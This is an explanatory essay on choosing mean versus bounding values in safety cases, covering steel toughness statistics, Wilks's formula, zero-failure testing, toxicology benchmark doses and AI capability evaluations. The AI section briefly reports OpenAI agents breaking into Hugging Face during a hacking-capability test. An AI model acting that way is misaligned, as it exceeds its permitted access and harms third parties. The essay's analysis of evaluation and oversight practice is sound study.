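# Bounding values and mean values in safety cases and AI capability evaluations

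## What a mean and a bounding value report

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Much of that evidence consists of measurements, e.g. how tough a batch of steel is, how often a valve sticks, or how much radiation a worker would receive in an accident. Repeated measurements rarely agree, so whoever writes the case has to decide which number to compare with the limit. They can use the mean, which is the sum of the results divided by how many there are, or a bounding value, which is a pessimistic number chosen so that the true value should be no worse. The same results can therefore meet the limit if the analyst uses the mean but fail to meet it if they use a bounding value.

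Most of the vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the automotive, healthcare and high-rise building sectors have since adopted them too. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, is rewriting the principles its inspectors use to judge safety cases. It published a draft for consultation on 27 July and intends to publish the final text by the end of the year (ONR, 2026). The draft's accompanying *Glossary of terms* (ONR, 2026) defines a best estimate as the most accurate description an analyst can reach without deliberate bias. An analysis is conservative when its models, data and assumptions should lead to a result on the safe side of the best estimate. The Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism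 in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, uses nearly the same definition of conservatism, taken from the 2014 edition of the principles.

### Ten toughness results

Suppose that a manufacturer is building a pressure vessel. Toughness is a metal's resistance to the growth of a crack, and engineers measure it in megapascals times the square root of a metre (MPa√m). A stress analysis shows that a crack too small for inspectors to find will stay put as long as the toughness is at least 100. A laboratory breaks ten specimens of the steel and gets these results (invented, like the rest of the example), from lowest to highest:

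92, 104, 108, 111, 115, 118, 121, 126, 131, 144

Engineers use "scatter" to mean the spread of results from nominally identical tests. Here the results range from 92 to 144, with a mean of 117 and a standard deviation of about 15. The safety margin is the distance between the value the analyst uses and the limit. The steel has a margin of 17 if the analyst uses the mean, but falls short of the limit by 8 if the analyst uses the lowest result.

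Both figures are valid. The best estimate of this steel's average toughness is 117, and one specimen measured 92. A crack starts where the metal is too weak for the local stress, even if the steel half a metre away is tough. A manufacturer who reports only the 117 therefore leaves out the most important fact for the vessel's safety, which is that one specimen in ten was below the limit.

The lowest of the ten results, 92, is only the observed extreme and not yet a bounding value, because an eleventh specimen might come in at 88. ONR's glossary has a related term, the bounding case, for a situation that is "more extreme than any member of the class" it represents, whereas the lowest of ten results is a member of its class. Setting a limit that a stated share of all the steel will satisfy requires a further statistical step, calculating a tolerance bound from the sample.

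### Two reasons for distrusting a mean

Scatter is the more familiar reason. The mean can meet the limit while many individual items fail it, and more testing does not change this. If the laboratory tested a thousand specimens, it would know the average toughness to within a unit or so, but toughness would still vary as much from piece to piece.

The Safety Directors Forum describes a case with a radioactive liquid whose activity varies. An analyst who uses the average activity may calculate that an accident would give a worker a dose just under 20 millisieverts (mSv), a threshold above which UK operators carry out a fuller and deliberately conservative analysis of the fault. But there may be a significant probability that the dose exceeds the threshold. The most active liquid in the range may also be so radioactive that it heats itself. This is a cliff edge, a point where a small change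 in an input causes a large rise in harm. The heat can cause accidents that would not happen with cool liquid, and an analyst who has used only the average will have left them out of the safety case.

The guide also gives figures for the alpha activity of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste. In gigabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity, the mean is 0.3, the 99th centile is 3.4 and the highest value to date is 29, nearly a hundred times the mean. Even with 10,000 results, the highest observed value is not a bound, because the next sampling campaign could find a higher one. The operator would then face demands to redo the calculations, so the guide does not unreservedly recommend using the highest value.

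A mean can also mislead when the results hardly scatter, if the specimens do not represent the system. Suppose all ten toughness results had fallen between 115 and 119, but the laboratory had tested the steel at room temperature and the vessel will carry its load in the cold, where many steels turn brittle. The mean and the lowest result would both pass, but neither would be good evidence about the vessel in service. Using the lowest result instead of the mean would not help, because it is a bound only for warm steel. The safety case lacks representative data, i.e. results from the same population and conditions as the system in use.

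In a less clear-cut example, operators had a store of old waste drums with very little record of where they came from. One drum leaked, and analysis of the leak found uranium but no plutonium. Yet a monitor that scanned the closed drums gave significant plutonium readings for all of them, including the one that leaked. The readings might have been false, since the monitor had difficulty screening out a common form of uranium. The difference matters because a gram of plutonium inside the body gives roughly the same dose as a million grams of uranium. The Safety Directors Forum concludes that the operator may reasonably assume the leaking drum contains uranium. For the other drums, it concludes that the only justifiable course is probably to treat the plutonium readings as real, even though this makes the safety case harder to write.

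A single good sample from one drum has no lowest or highest result, and the guide notes that an average or a 90th centile does not apply to it. The pessimism had to come from measurements of the right drums with a worse instrument. The same pattern seems to hold generally. More results from the same source help to describe scatter statistically, but dealing with unrepresentative data requires different data or, failing that, an assumption that someone must defend about how far the tested items might differ from the real ones.

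### Which end is conservative

A conservative value errs in the direction of greater harm. For toughness, strength and the reliability of a safeguard, that means the lowest value. But engineers often express reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the safeguard fails on one occasion when someone needs it, and then the conservative value is the highest.

For a radiation dose, the bounding value is also the highest. The Safety Directors Forum illustrates conservatism with an accident in which the best estimate of a worker's dose is 15 mSv and the conservative estimate is 60 mSv. It also describes a hypothetical operator who uses a waste activity below the highest on record and calculates a dose of 19 mSv, just under the 20 mSv threshold. The highest activity would have given 160 mSv. This is the toughness example with high and low reversed.

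Some quantities can cause problems when they are either too high or too low, so assuming a high value can be conservative for one problem and wrong for the other. Designers of one nuclear facility gave a tank of self-heating liquor four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquor they could expect, but apparently gave little thought to cooler liquor. The liquor was over-cooled, and the operators had to take two of the coils out of use.

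The direction of harm also affects how suitable the mean is as an estimate. "Best estimate" might refer to the mean, the median (the middle value) or the mode (the most common value). The guide favours the mean because nuclear quantities often have a long tail of high values, which pulls the mean upwards as the uncertainty grows. This bias is on the safe side for doses, but it would be on the unsafe side for toughness, since a few exceptionally tough specimens would raise the mean without making the weak ones any tougher. It makes little difference in the ten results above, where the median is 116.5, but it is a reason to check whether high or low values are harmful before preferring the mean in another field.

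### Capability scores and AI safety cases

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, rather than what it tends to do. A higher score for a dangerous capability is worse, just as a higher dose is, so the conservative score is the highest one. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework with such thresholds, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the thresholds in all three as triggers for stronger security and deployment controls. The highest score depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation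 experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

A capability score and a toughness result are different kinds of evidence. Pulling a steel specimen apart measures how much that specimen could withstand. A model that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt, so tests will tend to underestimate capability, which is the unsafe direction for an error. The limit for a capability is also less firm. An engineer can calculate the figure of 100 for the vessel from its loads and the size of the crack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy, in which the company conceded that the exact threshold for some potentially serious capabilities was not yet clear.

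An AI safety case, like a nuclear one, is a structured argument supported by evidence. The argument is that the developer can safely train the model further, use it internally or release it. Feakins and colleagues date the surge of interest to 2024, when the AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Early proponents justified adopting the method by pointing to its long use in industries where failures kill people.

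Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases have adopted enough of the method used in other industries. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases mostly start from a finished model, and their main evidence is that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. If this criticism is right, an AI safety case depends more on test scores than a nuclear one does, and it matters more which score the developer reports.

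OpenAI moved further towards safety cases after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, and that a model now had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

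Law is another reason to use safety cases. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that has to explain its risk assessments to outsiders needs a format for doing so, and the safety case is arguably the most developed one available.

### Who has to justify the number

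In the nuclear industry, ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, leaves legal responsibility for an adequate case with the operator, whoever in the organisation drafts it. The guide asks for appropriate conservatism without "excessive pessimism", so an operator cannot satisfy it by always reporting the worst number available. The kind of number ONR wants also depends on its use. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft now under revision, lists material properties among the uncertainties that operators should offset with conservatism, which would cover the ten toughness results. However, ONR asks for realistic or best-estimate figures for comparing a facility's overall risk with the general benchmarks of tolerable risk.

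AI developers have so far written many of these rules for themselves. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The guidelines also promise auditors enough access to check the argument. These are real checks, but the leaders with the veto work for the company that wants to go ahead with the run.

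The question, then, is which number the analyst should compare with the limit, and who should have to justify the choice. The burden of proof matters because ten toughness results are so little evidence. If the manufacturer has to show that 117 is good enough, it will probably fail, and so will the regulator if it has to show that 117 is not good enough.

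## What the lowest result in a sample proves

The lowest of the ten toughness results was 92, and an analyst might well call it "the lower bound" for the steel. Engineers use that phrase for at least four quantities. For these ten results, the four range from 20 to about 108, and the vessel needs 100, so a reader learns very little from the phrase alone.

### Four quantities called the lower bound

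The observed minimum, 92, describes only the ten pieces of metal that the laboratory broke, while the other three quantities are claims about steel that nobody has tested.

A confidence bound on the mean is a value that the true average is unlikely to lie beyond, given the sample. Dividing the standard deviation (14.7) by the square root of ten gives the standard error, 4.6, which measures how far an average of ten results typically differs from the true average. Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 1.83 for ten results and 95% confidence. The sample average is 117, so the bound is 117 − 1.83 × 4.6, or 108.5. "95% confidence" means that if many laboratories repeated the test and calculation, about 95% of their bounds would lie below the true average. The bound of 108.5 is above the limit of 100, but it applies only to the average.

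A tolerance bound is a limit that a stated share of all items will satisfy, with a stated level of confidence. Engineers often set both figures at 95% and write "95/95". Aerospace design values for material strength are tolerance bounds too. For the ten results, the usual method subtracts 2.91 standard deviations from the mean, which gives 74. The manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the steel has a toughness above 74, well short of the 100 it needs.

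A physical limit comes from theory rather than from the sample. BS 7910, the British standard for judging flaws in metal structures, has a formula for brittle fracture in which toughness falls as the crack front gets longer, because a longer front passes through more metal and is more likely to meet a weak spot. In the formula, toughness never falls below 20 MPa√m, however long the front. Such floors are partly assumed. The standard also uses 20 in a related formula, but Maljaars, Rózsás and colleagues used 30 there in *Uncertainty quantification of the failure assessment diagram for flawed steel components* (2022), because they found 20 inconsistent with other equations in the standard.

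| Quantity | Value (MPa√m) | What it applies to | Effect of further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound on the mean | 108.5 | The average of all the steel | Tends to rise towards the true mean |
| Observed minimum | 92 | The ten specimens | Falls or stays the same |
| Tolerance bound (95/95) | 74 | At least 95% of the steel | Tends to rise towards the true 5th percentile |
| Physical limit (assumed) | 20 | Every piece | None |

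### Fifty-nine results instead of ten

The lowest result can itself serve as a tolerance bound if there are enough results. Take the 5th percentile of the steel, i.e. the toughness that 5% of it falls below. A specimen chosen at random has a 0.95 chance of being tougher than that. If the specimens are independent, the chance that all n of them are tougher is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. In every other case at least one specimen, and therefore the lowest, falls below the 5th percentile:

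P(lowest result is below the 5th percentile) = 1 − 0.95^n

For n = 10, this probability is 40%. So a manufacturer who claims that 95% of the steel will exceed the lowest of ten results is more likely to be wrong than right. The probability is 94.9% for 58 results and 95.2% for 59, so 59 is the smallest sample whose lowest result is a 95/95 bound.

The formula comes from the statistician Samuel Wilks. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, derive it for the highest of N results, which is the relevant one for a quantity such as reactor temperature. In their notation the confidence is 1 − γ^N, where γ is the share of the population that the bound should cover. They restate what the formula means because they have seen engineers misinterpret it. The share and the confidence are separate quantities, and an analyst can accept less confidence to cover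 a larger share. The highest of 59 results covers 95% of the population with 95% confidence, but it also covers 98% with 70% confidence. Likewise, the lowest of the ten toughness results is a valid bound for a smaller share of the steel. At 95% confidence that share is 74%, so up to 26% of the steel might be weaker than 92.

Wilks's method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It needs only independent random draws from one population, with results on a continuous scale. This suits nuclear analysts, who simulate accidents with a computer model whose inputs are uncertain. They run the model 59 times, drawing the inputs at random each time, and compare the worst output with the limit. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulatory frameworks. Computing time is a weaker reason to stop at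 59 runs than it may once have been. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) ran 3,500 simulations of a large loss-of-coolant accident in two weeks on fourteen PCs to compare the results with Wilks's bound.

Pál and Makai object that the bound is not repeatable. They replaced the reactor model with random numbers from a known, skewed distribution and drew a thousand samples of 59. In about 940 of the samples, the highest value lay above the true 95th percentile, close to the 952 that theory predicts. But the highest values ranged from 22 to 132, while the true percentile was about 28. If an analyst draws a second sample of 59, there is an even chance that the second bound will be higher than the first.

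This is a good reason not to treat the worst of 59 runs as a measurement of the plant. It seems a weaker objection to using that result as a bound, since about 94% of the samples put the bound on the safe side. However, the bound often lies far beyond the percentile, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the results may be overly conservative. With 93 runs, the analyst can discard the worst output and use the second worst as the 95/95 bound, which will usually be steadier and closer to the percentile.

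More runs are also the only protection against rare failures. Suppose 1% of a plant's possible states would break the safety limit. The chance that 59 random runs miss all of them is 0.99^59, or 55%. The calculation is still correct in such a case, because a 95/95 bound leaves up to 5% of states uncovered by design, but it does not show that the plant will never break the limit.

Pál and Makai prefer a sign test, which counts the results on the safe side of the limit and calculates a confidence bound on the proportion. In the toughness example, nine of the ten specimens reached 100, and an exact calculation gives 95% confidence that at least 61% of the steel would do so. This is arguably the most useful figure so far for the vessel because it refers directly to the limit. It also shows how little ten results can establish. A 95/95 claim would need 99 successes in 100, by Pál and Makai's approximate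 formula.

### Assuming a normal distribution

Few manufacturers can afford to break 59 specimens from every batch of steel. The usual alternative is to assume that toughness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and to set the bound at

mean − k × standard deviation

If the analyst knew the true mean and standard deviation, k would be 1.645, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. A sample gives only estimates of both, so k has to be larger. (The exact k is the 95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√n, divided by √n.) The table in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives a 95/95 factor of 7.66 for three results, 5.15 for four, 4.20 for five, 3.71 for six and 2.91 for ten, which is the factor used to calculate the 74 above.

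These factors make the bound much lower when the sample is small. Three results with the same mean and standard deviation as the ten would give a bound of 5, which is below even the assumed physical limit. Under this method, three tests on steel with so much scatter prove practically nothing.

Assuming a curve reduces the number of tests needed, but it makes the bound depend on the curve's shape below the lowest result, where there are no data. Sandia National Laboratories' slides *The Use of Safety Factors to Bound Uncertainty in Data* (2017) give an extreme example. In seven tests, the energy at which a material failed had a mean of 64.0 and a standard deviation of 1.69. The calculated probability of failure at an energy of 52.3 was one in a billion. Seven tests contain no direct information about events that rare, so almost all the support for that figure came from the assumption that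 the results follow a bell curve.

Another slide lists ten failure energies, with a mean of 28.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. It selects 26.2 as the energy at which the component would fail one time in a million, but one of the ten specimens failed at 24.4. The printed mean and standard deviation match the data only if the highest and lowest values are removed. There may have been a good reason to remove them, but the slide does not give one. With all ten values, the standard deviation is 1.5. The slides' method also treats the standard deviation as exactly known. Using all ten values and allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation lowers the bound for a failure probability of 1%, at 95% confidence, from the slide's 27.1 to about 22.

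The observed minimum is a useful check on the calculated one-in-a-million value. If a specimen has already failed below that value, the analyst should suspect the distribution, the data or the arithmetic before attributing the failure to bad luck.

### Tests that can only pass or fail

A protection system either shuts the reactor down when it should or it does not, so there is no scatter from which to calculate a standard deviation. If it passes every test, its observed failure rate is zero. Zero is the best estimate in the statistical sense (the value that makes the results most likely), but nobody would accept it as the true probability of failure on demand.

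The bound follows from the same reasoning as Wilks's formula. Let q be the probability that the system fails on one demand. It passes n independent tests with probability (1 − q)^n, which shrinks as q grows. The analyst chooses a small probability α, e.g. 0.01 for 99% confidence, and rejects any value of q that would have made an unbroken run of passes less likely than α. The largest value that survives is where (1 − q)^n = α, so

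upper bound on q = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 59 passes and α = 0.05, the bound is just under 5%. The numbers are the same as before because a specimen below the 5th percentile can be treated as a failure with a probability of 5%.

The best-known British application is the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, described tests planned for the second half of that year on a representative set of the equipment. According to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, engineers tested the final version of the system with 5,000 simulated demands. They aimed to support a failure probability of 10^-3, or one in a thousand, at the 99% confidence that ONR recommended.

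If all 5,000 tests pass, the 99% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 1 − 0.01^(1/5000), or 0.00092, slightly below the claimed 0.001. Supporting that claim would have taken at least 4,603 tests without a failure, or 2,995 at 95% confidence. Claiming a failure probability of 10^-4 at 99% confidence takes about ten times as many, roughly 46,000.

The engineers also have to justify several assumptions, which Bishop and Povyakalo take from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The simulated demands must occur in the same proportions as real ones, so someone has to estimate how often coolant leaks, pump failures and control rod faults happen and how each affects temperatures and pressures in the plant. The tests must be independent, which is plausible for a protection system because it resets to the same state after each shutdown. The engineers also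 need a reliable way to recognise a failure, which is fairly easy when every simulated accident should end in a shutdown.

A program given identical inputs will always succeed or always fail, so the randomness is in which demands arrive. The probability q is the chance that a demand reaches a defective region of the program.

A single failure in 5,000 tests would raise the 99% bound to about 0.0013, and the claim of one in a thousand would no longer hold. Bishop and Povyakalo say that in this exceptional event the engineers would correct the software and test it again from scratch. They would have to start again because the 4,999 passes came from the uncorrected software.

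Only one component of the protection system at Sizewell B was available for statistical testing, so Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what can be concluded about a whole system from separate tests of its components. They assume, pessimistically, that different programs may fail on exactly the same inputs, and look for the least-tested combination of components whose joint failure would disable the system. For a system with three different programs that fails when any two of them fail, 2,500 failure-free tests of each program support about the same bound as 5,000 failure-free tests of the complete system. This requires 7,500 component tests instead of 5,000 system tests, which may be worthwhile if the whole system is never in one place to be tested.

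### Why a manufacturer might stop at three tests

The main objection to a rule based on the lowest result is that adding tests can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a manufacturer who wants a high number has an incentive to test as little as the rule allows.

If the toughness of a steel like the one in the example follows a normal distribution with a true mean of 117 and a standard deviation of 14.7, about one piece in eight is below the limit of 100.

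| Number of tests | Average lowest result | Chance that every result reaches 100 | 95/95 tolerance bound, if the sample also has mean 117 and standard deviation 14.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 105 | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 100 | 52% | 55 |
| 10 | 94 | 27% | 74 |
| 59 | 83 | 0.04% | 87 |

Under a "lowest result" rule, a manufacturer who does three tests has a two-in-three chance of getting this steel accepted. A more careful manufacturer who does 59 tests on the same steel, at about twenty times the cost, has almost no chance.

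The tolerance bound moves the other way and tends to rise as the sample grows. This steel would pass only by chance, because its true 5th percentile is 93. But for a better steel, with a mean of 140 and the same scatter, ten typical results would give a bound of 97, which narrowly fails, and twenty would give 105, which passes. A manufacturer that is confident in its steel therefore has a reason to pay for the extra ten tests.

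Steel standards have tried to reduce the problem with a rule called the minimum of three equivalent. The analyst uses the lowest result if there are three to five tests, the second lowest if there are six to ten, and the third lowest if there are eleven to fifteen (Ozawa, Kawabata and Mikami, 2022, *Proposal of New MOTE Methods for Brittle Fracture Toughness Determination*). The rule is meant to give roughly the same value as the lowest of three tests, but the value still depends on when testing stops. For the steel in the table, the value it gives averages 105 with three tests, 100 with five, and 108 with six.

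A manufacturer with five results can therefore order a sixth test without any risk of lowering the value the rule selects, because the second lowest of six results can never be below the lowest of the first five. The same is true of an eleventh test for a manufacturer with ten results. In the example, the rule already selects the second lowest result, 104, so the vessel passes even though one specimen measured 92. Ozawa and colleagues found the dependence on the number of tests unacceptable and proposed two replacements that gave a constant value regardless of the number of tests, in many cases with less variation than the existing rule.

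Even if the rule did exactly what its name suggests, the lowest of three results would be weak evidence. It has only a 14% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, and there is an even chance that more than a fifth of the steel is weaker. Maljaars and colleagues compared BS 7910's predictions with 86 large-scale tests of cracked steel plates and tubular joints. When they based the predictions on three toughness tests, an appreciable number of the plates failed at a lower load than predicted. They recommend adding a safety margin, and suggest that the average of three tests, with a margin calculated from such comparisons, would be a better basis than the minimum. They also report another researcher's view that ten toughness tests give a reasonably accurate estimate, but note that testing every batch this much may be too expensive for a new structure and impossible for an existing one.

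The objection applies mainly to rules that set no number of tests, or set a low minimum that most applicants then treat as the target. If a regulator fixes the number in advance, and does not let the manufacturer discard results or start again with the same steel, nobody gains by stopping early. Wilks's 59 is a rule of this kind.

### The same incentive in toxicology

Toxicologists who set safe levels for chemicals have had a similar problem for decades. They traditionally start from the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in an animal study that produced no statistically significant harm. Regulators divide it by a safety factor to get an acceptable daily intake for people, so a company that wants to sell a chemical will prefer a high NOAEL.

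An effect is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it, so an effect must be larger to be significant in a small study. *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump, 1984) gives an example in which rats on a chemical have an average of 18.4 g of liver fat and untreated rats have 15.1 g, with a standard deviation of 10 g in both groups. With 100 rats in each group, the difference is 2.3 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With 25 in each group, it is 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce, and the same dose may count as a no-effect level. Crump called this a "topsy-turvy state of affairs" that penalised companies for running large studies. Regulators had to set minimum sample sizes, and many studies used exactly the minimum.

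As with steel, the applicant gets a more favourable number by testing less, though the mechanism differs slightly because a toxicologist compares group averages instead of picking out the worst animal. A small group may show no illness even when the true rate is substantial. By the zero-failure formula, if none of 20 animals falls ill at some dose, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of illness is 14%. With 50 animals it is 6%.

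*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), makes the same point about real studies. It reports that, for effects that an animal either has or does not have, the undetected effect at the NOAEL could exceed 10%, and the estimated effect there averages close to 10%. A finding of "no observed effect" therefore depends on the study as much as on the chemical.

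Crump's alternative was the benchmark dose. The toxicologist first chooses a small but measurable increase in harm, such as 10% more animals affected, then fits a curve to the results at all the doses and finds the dose that corresponds to that increase. The safety assessment uses a lower confidence limit on this dose. Crump used "benchmark dose" for the limit itself, but EFSA calls the estimated dose the BMD and its lower limit the BMDL.

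An invented example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose a dose of 100 mg harms 10% of the animals in a study and no untreated animals are affected. That is 2 out of 20 animals in a small study and 10 out of 100 in a large one. The small study's result is not statistically significant, so 100 mg qualifies as a NOAEL. The large study's result is highly significant, so the NOAEL must be a lower dose.

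One of the simplest of Crump's curves assumes no background effect and no threshold, so the risk at dose d is 1 − e^(−qd). Fitted to the same results, it gives a benchmark dose of 100 mg for a 10% effect in both studies. At 95% confidence, the true rate of harm at 100 mg could be as high as 28% in the small study but only 16% in the large one. Converting those rates back into doses gives lower limits of 32 mg and 59 mg, so the company that tested more animals can now justify nearly twice the dose.

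The benchmark approach can also make a second study unnecessary. A NOAEL has to be one of the tested doses, so if even the lowest dose has a significant effect, there is no NOAEL. Crump describes a hypothetical company that has to spend two more years on a second study for this reason, although the results only confirm the curve that was visible in the first.

EFSA now prefers the benchmark dose method, unconditionally for its own assessments. COT, the UK government's advisory committee on toxicity, updated its annex *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* in February 2026. The annex repeats the criticism that the NOAEL discourages larger and better-designed studies.

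The lower limit still depends on the statistical model, just as the normal tolerance bound does. In 2022 EFSA's guidance switched to Bayesian methods, which combine the data with assumptions, made beforehand, about which curves are plausible. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, formally disagreed, and one of its main concerns was that the old and new software gave different benchmark doses (minutes published by EFSA, 2024). *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) defends the Bayesian approach with simulations based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. EFSA's accuracy criterion requires the upper limit on the benchmark dose to be less than fifty times the lower one. With the older methods, 3% of the estimates met it, compared with 83% with the Bayesian ones. The simulated animals were the same, so some of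 that improvement presumably comes from the added assumptions. A company can narrow the interval by testing more animals or by assuming more about the curve, so a regulator who wants to encourage testing has to check which the company did.

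## When the mean is the right number, or the safer one

A bound suits the question of whether one vessel or one protection system is good enough. Safety analysts generally need means for totals and comparisons, such as how many deaths to expect from a power station each year or which of two faults to spend money on first. The mean is also a cautious choice when a system must never fail, because an analyst who treats the system's average failure probability as the true one will make a forecast that is either correct or too pessimistic.

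### Adding up risks

The expected harm from a set of possible accidents is the sum of each accident's probability multiplied by its consequence:

expected harm = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

The argument for means assumes that the aim is to keep low the sum of each outcome's probability, p, times its consequences. Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so each p has a range of plausible values. But if the consequences are known, the expected total depends only on the mean of each p, not on the spread around it, because each p is multiplied by a constant. The mean of a total is also the sum of the individual means, even when the quantities are correlated, whereas the sum of several 95% bounds is generally not a 95% bound on the total.

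Comparing risks by their upper bounds can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose two faults at a plant would do equal harm. The first has long records, which give a mean probability of 3 in 10,000 a year and an upper bound of 4 in 10,000. The second is a new kind of fault with little data, and has a mean of 1 in 10,000 and an upper bound of 10 in 10,000. An operator who ranks faults by their bounds will deal with the second first. But if the means are right, the first would cause three times as many accidents across many such plants. The second fault's high bound mostly reflects a lack of data, which is a reason to collect more.

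American nuclear regulation follows this reasoning. A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often each sequence of failures would cause an accident and adds up the results. Because the inputs are uncertain, the total is a distribution, and a regulator could compare its mean, its 95th percentile or some other value with the acceptance guideline. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) quotes guidance that specifies the mean for most regulatory applications. The analyst has to take this mean from the final distribution, after carrying the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses bounding analyses when the assessment leaves out a possible contributor to risk, because the calculated mean doesn't include that contributor.

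The premise that only the total matters is disputable. Strigini and Wright note that some regulators are deliberately stricter about one accident that kills many people than about many small accidents with the same expected number of deaths. An analyst can allow for this by giving large accidents extra weight in c and still use the mean of p.

### Why the average failure probability is pessimistic

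If operators restart a system after every failure, the expected number of failures over t demands is t times the mean failure probability, however uncertain that probability is. For a reactor's protection system, the first failure may be a catastrophe, so the important quantity is the probability that the system never fails during its service life.

As in zero-failure testing, a system with a known probability of failure on demand, q, survives t demands with probability (1 − q)^t. Strigini and Wright prove that if q is uncertain, with mean q*, then

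probability of surviving t demands ≥ (1 − q*)^t

Suppose a system is equally likely to have no fault (q = 0) or to fail on 2% of demands (q = 0.02). The mean failure probability is 0.01, and an analyst who uses it as the true value will predict a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of surviving 100 demands. But a faultless system is certain to survive and a faulty one survives with probability 0.98^100, or 13%, so the true chance is the average of the two, 57%.

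Both calculations imply an average of one failure per 100 demands, if someone restarts the system after each failure. In the real mixture, the faulty systems would average two failures each and the faultless ones none. A second failure does no harm if the first ended the system's service, so it is better for failures to be concentrated in a few bad systems than spread evenly over all of them.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Plotted against q, the curve (1 − q)^t is convex, which means that it sags, so the average of two points on the curve lies above the curve's value at the average q. For two demands the algebra is short:

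mean of (1 − q)² = (1 − q*)² + variance of q

A variance cannot be negative, so uncertainty about q can only raise the chance of survival. In the example, that chance rises from 0.9801 to 0.9802 over two demands, and the gap widens with more demands.

The true chance of survival can be much higher than the forecast. Strigini and Wright show that the best case for a given mean q* is a probability q* that the system always fails and a probability 1 − q* that it never fails, which gives a survival probability of 1 − q*. With a mean of 0.01, the chance of surviving 100 demands can therefore be anywhere from 37% to 99%.

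Means are a weaker basis for ranking systems that must not fail even once. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose probability of failure per demand, q, is almost certainly close to 10^-4 with one whose mean q is 10^-2 but which is probably faultless. The first has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, and the second nearly 99%. The second system is therefore almost ten times less likely to fail over those demands, even though its mean q is a hundred times higher. A lower mean guarantees better survival only while the number of demands is below roughly the ratio of the two means, which is 100 in this case.

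### When a wider range is the optimistic choice

Strigini and Wright quote a handbook on estimating the inputs to probabilistic risk assessments, according to which analysts often assign a larger variance than the data call for in order "to be conservative". For the survival of a single system, a larger variance can make the prediction less conservative. Suppose a manufacturer and a regulator agree on a mean failure probability of 0.01, but the regulator insists on a wide interval around it. If that interval amounts to even odds of 0 and 0.02, it raises the predicted probability of surviving 100 demands from 37% to 57%. An overconfident expert who gave too narrow a range around the right mean would have led to a lower and therefore safer prediction.

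Strigini and Wright accept that, if the only goal is to avoid a first failure, a regulator should logically prefer an erratic product to a predictable one with the same average. They doubt that many regulators would do so. In one of their scenarios, a system meets its target for lifetime accident risk, but there is a 1% chance that its true risk is fifty times the target. If that system had an accident, the people who approved it would face condemnation for licensing something highly dangerous. The managers of the Ariane 5 rocket attracted this sort of criticism after a design fault made the failure of its first flight certain, whereas people might have blamed bad luck if the fault had had only a one in a thousand chance of destroying the rocket.

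Fear of hindsight is a poor reason to choose a riskier system. Strigini and Wright also give a better reason, which is that the evidence for a wide distribution may be weak. A conventional design may have a narrow range because thousands of copies have been in service for years, while an innovative design may have a wide range simply because no assessor can rule out surprises. The new design's extra predicted survival comes from the chance that it is nearly perfect, and someone has to justify that chance too. An analyst who uses the mean as the true value takes no credit for that chance.

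### Redundant components

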